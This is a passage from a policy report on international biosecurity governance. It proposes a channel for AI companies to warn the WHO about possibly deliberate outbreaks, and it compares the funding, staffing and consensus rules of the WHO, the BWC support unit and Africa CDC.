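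Governments could create the missing channel from AI companies without a new organisation. Under the International Health Regulations, every country already has a national contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. The company's home government could name one office to receive urgent warnings about biology, and that office could send a short message to the national contact point, which would forward it to the WHO. In the message, the office would say that a specific outbreak might be deliberate and describe anything that could help doctors protect themselves and their patients. Names and full conversations would go to the police by the usual route. The WHO would then alert the Africa CDC and UNODA under its agreements with them.

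This would cut the number of handovers before the warning reached the WHO from five to three, and it would keep most of the criminal evidence away from health workers. It would depend on the company recognising a real threat among many false alarms, and on its government being willing to tell a foreign health ministry that one of its own companies might be involved.

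## Whether the institutions have the money, members and agreement to act

Somebody at the WHO or the Africa CDC would have to be available at any hour to receive and understand such a warning. Some people argue that the system fails here because the institutions have enough authority but lack the money and staff to use it. If so, governments should fund the existing bodies properly before creating new ones. But if the main problem is a lack of authority, the extra money would go to bodies that still have no say over AI developers.

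| Measure | WHO | BWC and its support unit | Africa CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about $2.1 billion a year | About $1.4 million a year around 2020 | Grants worth $463 million over several years (2026); $52.9 million in cash (end of 2025) |
| All staff | About 9,400 in January 2025, before large cuts | Four posts (2025) | 620 (2026) |
| Staff working on biosecurity | No total reported; 20 outside advisers on dual-use research (2024) | All four | A dedicated unit with 40% of its planned staff (mid-2025) |
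| Staff with AI expertise | No total reported | No total reported | No total reported |
| Members | 194 states, two departures unconfirmed (May 2026) | 190 parties (end of 2025) | Serves 55 states (2026) |
| Decision rule | Votes, with two-thirds needed for treaties; usually seeks consensus | Consensus | African Union leaders decide by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds |
| Main funders | Members' fees and voluntary donors; the United States paid nearly a fifth until 2025 | The parties | Outside partners; member states pay for 37 posts (2026) |

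None of the three institutions appears to publish how many of its staff understand AI, and the number is probably small. Governments have funded work on AI and biosecurity at home. The British government's £100 million for its AI Biosecurity Lab would cover the costs of the Biological Weapons Convention, at their 2020 level, for more than 80 years.

### The WHO without American money

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO. When the country joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for that fiscal year. The year has passed, and the American flag no longer flies outside the WHO's headquarters. But the United States has not paid its fees for 2024 or 2025, about $260 million in all, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for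 reset* (2026). The WHO could therefore argue that the country has not met its own conditions for leaving.

The United States provided nearly a fifth of the WHO's budget and 34% of its funding for health emergencies in 2024 and 2025. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts the immediate gap at about $600 million by the end of 2025. China has promised an extra $500 million, but this will be spread over the years to 2030. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. By early 2026 it had lost 1,241 posts, and 1,162 staff had left or were leaving through retirement or moves elsewhere.

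In May the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members that he expected the WHO to have 90% of its $4.2 billion base budget. Swissinfo also reports a remaining gap of $1.05 billion, which is 25% of that budget. The figures differ probably because the 90% includes money that donors have not yet paid or formally promised.

The total also hides shortages in particular programmes, because donors often restrict their gifts to specific purposes. The WHO cannot move money given for polio vaccines to laboratory security. Tedros said such conditions had left "pockets of poverty" in several areas, including emergency preparedness, according to Anews' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026).

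WHO Africa reports a funding gap of $662 million in the region's base programmes, about 60% of the gap for the whole organisation. The gap remains even though WHO Africa's *Programme Budget 2026-2027* (2025) gives the region $447 million in flexible funds, which is 24% of the total and more than any other region gets.

The WHO's main remedy is to rely more on membership fees. In 2022 its members approved a plan for fees to cover half the base budget, with increases until 2031. Fees are more dependable than gifts because every member owes them, and the WHO can spend them where it sees a need. However, a member can still refuse to pay, as the American arrears show.

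The American departure also matters beyond money, because a warning from an American AI company about an outbreak abroad would probably have to reach the WHO through a government that says it has left the organization.

### Four posts in Geneva

The BWC has nearly as many members as the WHO but a tiny fraction of its money. Around 2020 the treaty cost its parties roughly $1.4 million a year, including meetings. The 2022 Review Conference then added more meeting days and a fourth post in the Implementation Support Unit. If the parties approve the new science and cooperation mechanisms without adding staff, the same small unit would have to serve those too.

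Late payments have caused problems out of proportion to the sums involved. The treaty's parties divide its costs roughly as the UN divides its own, so one large country that pays late can leave the account short. The UN generally does not commit money for a treaty's meetings until it has the cash. After arrears had put meetings at risk, the parties set up a working capital fund in 2018 to cover temporary shortages, but it depends on voluntary contributions. The UN is also poorly placed to help, since its core funding from donor countries fell by 27% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*.

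One result suggests that modest help can achieve a lot. The GHS Index team found that the number of African countries that had recently submitted the BWC's yearly confidence-building report rose from 13 in 2021 to 34 in 2026. The parties had not changed the duty to report, but donor governments in the Global Partnership had made these reports a priority in Africa, and the support unit had helped officials prepare them. The submitted reports may be incomplete, but the rise is hard to explain by anything other than the extra help.

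### Who pays for the Africa CDC

The Africa CDC has grown quickly while other health agencies have shrunk. Its staff rose from 262 in 2023 to 620 in 2026, according to Africa CDC's *An African Institution Will Not Be Put On Trial By Anonymous Sources* (2026). But African Union members pay for only 37 of these staff, and outside partners pay for the other 583 (94%). The agency's approved structure has 155 posts, so at least 465 jobs exist because a partner was willing to fund them.

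Devex's *Africa CDC's growing pains* describes how fragile the agency's funding looked in 2025. A donor report counted 43 grants, of which 33 had expired or would expire by the end of the year. The agency disputed the figures and said its portfolio was worth $150 million. It has since reported a portfolio of $463 million, so the feared collapse did not happen. The $463 million is the total value of its grant agreements, not its yearly income. Spread evenly over four years, for example, it would come to about $116 million a year.

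In September 2025, the heads of state who oversee Africa CDC noted a "persistent financing gap" that kept it from fully carrying out its mandate (*Decision of the Committee of Heads of State and Government*). Angola has since promised $5 million a year to the African Epidemics Fund, and the African Union has endorsed a campaign for similar contributions. Angola's pledge is generous by regional standards but equals only about 1% of the grant portfolio.

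Donors also need to trust Africa CDC with their money. In November 2026 the news site Health Policy Watch published anonymous allegations, still unproven, of intimidation and irregular appointments under the Director-General, Jean Kaseya. It also cited a letter in which the African Union's external auditors listed 49 weaknesses in financial procedures, according to Africanews' *Africa CDC : Jean Kaseya visé par des accusations de mauvaise gestion* (2026). Africa CDC rejected the article as politically motivated and pointed out that the same auditors had given its 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, the best available. Both statements can be true, since auditors may accept that accounts are accurate and still find the procedures behind them weak.

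Kaseya wants a second term when his first ends in February 2027. The agency's new board met on 22 and 23 November and asked for more documents before making its recommendation. It said the request did not stem from any allegation against him and that it would meet again before 15 December (Africa CDC's *Statement of the Governing Board of the Africa Centres for Disease Control* (2026)). Seven candidates are competing to become the WHO's next leader, and members will reduce the field to three in January, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026). Any arrangement on AI that depends on the two current directors working well together may have to start again within the year.

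### The Africa Health Security Index

The best comparison of African countries' health security capacity is the 2026 Africa Health Security Index, produced by the team behind the GHS Index. It covers 54 countries, with 190 questions about each, such as whether the government has a biosafety law or an emergency operations centre. Researchers answered the questions from public documents between June 2025 and January 2026, and two African universities helped check the answers. Each country gets a score in each of six categories, and a weighted sum of these gives its total from 0 to 100.

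The average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and 52 of the 54 countries improved by at least one point. Detecting and reporting outbreaks improved most, by 20 points. Average scores were much lower for biosecurity (14.9), biosafety (18.2) and oversight of dual-use research (1.85), which is the area closest to AI.

Some of these scores are low despite progress. The number of countries with an agency responsible for biosafety rules rose from one in 2021 to twelve by 2026. Eight governments now keep a record of which facilities hold dangerous pathogens, up from one. South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54. Six countries, including Uganda and Rwanda, have named an agency to oversee dual-use research, but none has a law requiring such oversight. At least seven countries have an active market for synthetic DNA, but no African country has a law requiring orders to be screened.

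A government gets credit in the index for a published plan even if nobody follows it, and may lose credit for a sound arrangement it has not published. This makes the spending figures especially hard to interpret. The share of countries with public evidence of recent national spending on epidemic preparedness fell from 61% in 2021 to 41% in 2026. Some of the governments no longer counted may have stopped spending, while others may have listed the spending under a different budget heading.

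### Did health aid to Africa fall by 70%?

The frequent claim that health aid to Africa has fallen by 70% since 2021 is not accurate as stated, and it seems inconsistent with a rising index.

The 70% figure spread from a press release of April 2025, in which Africa CDC said it expected "external health aid" to Africa to fall by that much between 2021 and 2025. In a later paper, NTI says that official development assistance, the standard measure of government aid, has already dropped by 70%. Africa CDC's *Africa's Health Financing in a New Era* (2025) contains the figures behind both claims. It attributes to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, a projection that Africa would receive $24 billion in development assistance in 2025, down from $80 billion in 2021. That is a 70% fall, but in all development assistance, which also pays for things like schools and roads, and not in health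 aid alone.

The $80 billion cannot be health aid to Africa. Total health aid to all countries peaked at about that level in 2021, according to a speaker from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, in CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*. Between the projection and the press release, a forecast about aid in general became a forecast about health aid, and then a statement about what had already happened.

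IHME estimated that health aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 25% between 2024 and 2025 (Euronews, 2025). It put worldwide health aid at $39.1 billion in 2025, less than half the 2021 peak (Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing*, 2025). Part of the decline since 2021 reflects the end of emergency spending on COVID-19, so the recent cuts look larger when 2025 is compared with 2021 than with 2024.

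The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that rich donors' direct health aid will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. It projects falls of 46.6% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 53.5% for Uganda, both of which are fighting Ebola. The cuts could badly hurt preparedness, because the poorest countries get almost 80% of their preparedness funding from abroad.

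The index can show gains since 2021 even though aid has been cut. Data collection began when many of the cuts were only a few months old, and the index's researchers warn that the scores may not fully reflect them. Laws and trained officials also remain after a grant ends, while laboratory supplies run out sooner. The next edition will therefore be a better test of whether the gains can last without the donors who helped pay for them.

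### How one state can block a result

The BWC's parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision, and more money would not change that. The chair presents a draft and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the meeting adopts it, even when many delegations dislike parts of it. If someone objects, the chair can offer weaker wording until the last objector gives way, or close the meeting without a result.

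Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are an example from AI. Governments discuss them under a 128-member treaty on conventional weapons that also works by consensus. At talks in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. A month earlier, 163 states, about 84% of the UN's members, had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, Anews reported. That would have been enough to win almost any vote.

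After a week in Geneva, the parties agreed only that government experts would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. WFTV reported that campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how well countries were carrying out the existing treaty.

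A shortage of money or expertise does not explain this result. Governments had discussed the subject for more than ten years, and the countries accused of holding up the talks are among those with the most experts. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the BWC talks, said that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

Several armies want autonomous weapons, whereas every party to the BWC has already given up biological ones, so agreement should be easier under the BWC. Consensus can be worth waiting for, because a text that Russia and the United States have accepted applies to countries with advanced weapons programmes. But the consensus rule suits a fast-moving technology badly, because a state that wants no new limits can block them by continuing to object.

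### Does money follow a mandate?

People who blame a lack of capacity expect new duties to achieve little until they are funded. They also expect a body's work to improve when it gets more help under the same mandate, and to suffer when it loses funding. Others argue that governments and donors are reluctant to fund a body with a vague role, so a clear mandate has to come first and the money will follow.

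The WHO's recent history fits the first view. Its responsibilities grew in 2025, when its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement and stronger health regulations came into force. In the same year it lost its largest donor and began cutting staff. The jump in African reports to the BWC also fits, since it came after officials received help, with no change to the treaty.

The Africa CDC is the best example for the second view. African leaders made it autonomous in 2022, and its directly managed grants then rose from $52 million in 2023 to $463 million, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Reports 95% Budget Use, Grants $463m*. The timing suggests that autonomy helped, but the agency also went from using 34% of its budget to using 95%, and donors may have given more because it had become better at spending what it had. Britain, for instance, approved direct funding after checking the agency's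 finances and management. Major outbreaks of mpox and Ebola also gave donors urgent reasons to contribute.

Even with its new powers, the agency did not get the money it needed quickly. allAfrica's *Africa CDC Makes Effort to Secure Funds for Africa's Health Security* reported that in April 2025, eight months after the agency declared mpox a continental emergency, the $429 million response plan was still $224 million short. Some partners had indicated they might not keep their promises. Much of the money eventually came, but an engineered outbreak could do great damage in eight months.

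The BWC's ban on biological weapons is as clear as any in international law, but after half a century the treaty supports only four posts. SIPRI also describes how hard it is to turn a strong norm into effective institutions. The BWC is still consistent with the second view, because the ban is a duty on states, and the support unit's mandate is only to run meetings and pass on information. Its budget is about right for that. The treaty against chemical weapons gave an organisation the job of inspecting factories and destruction sites, and required the parties to pay for it. That organisation has about 500 staff and a budget of more than €70 million a year.

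This comparison suggests that mandates get funded when they give a named body a specific job and oblige members to share the cost. Mandates that set a general aim and depend on voluntary contributions have a much worse record of getting funded. The BWC's proposed cooperation fund would rely on voluntary contributions.

Neither view explains the index's score of 1.85 for oversight of dual-use research. Parliaments can appoint an agency or require scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders without anyone's permission, and either step costs far less than building a laboratory. In the same five years, the share of African countries able to send samples to a laboratory from anywhere in the country rose from 19% to 56%, which took vehicles, staff and a good deal of money. Donors and ministers treated detection as urgent after COVID-19, but few seem to have felt the same about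 misuse.
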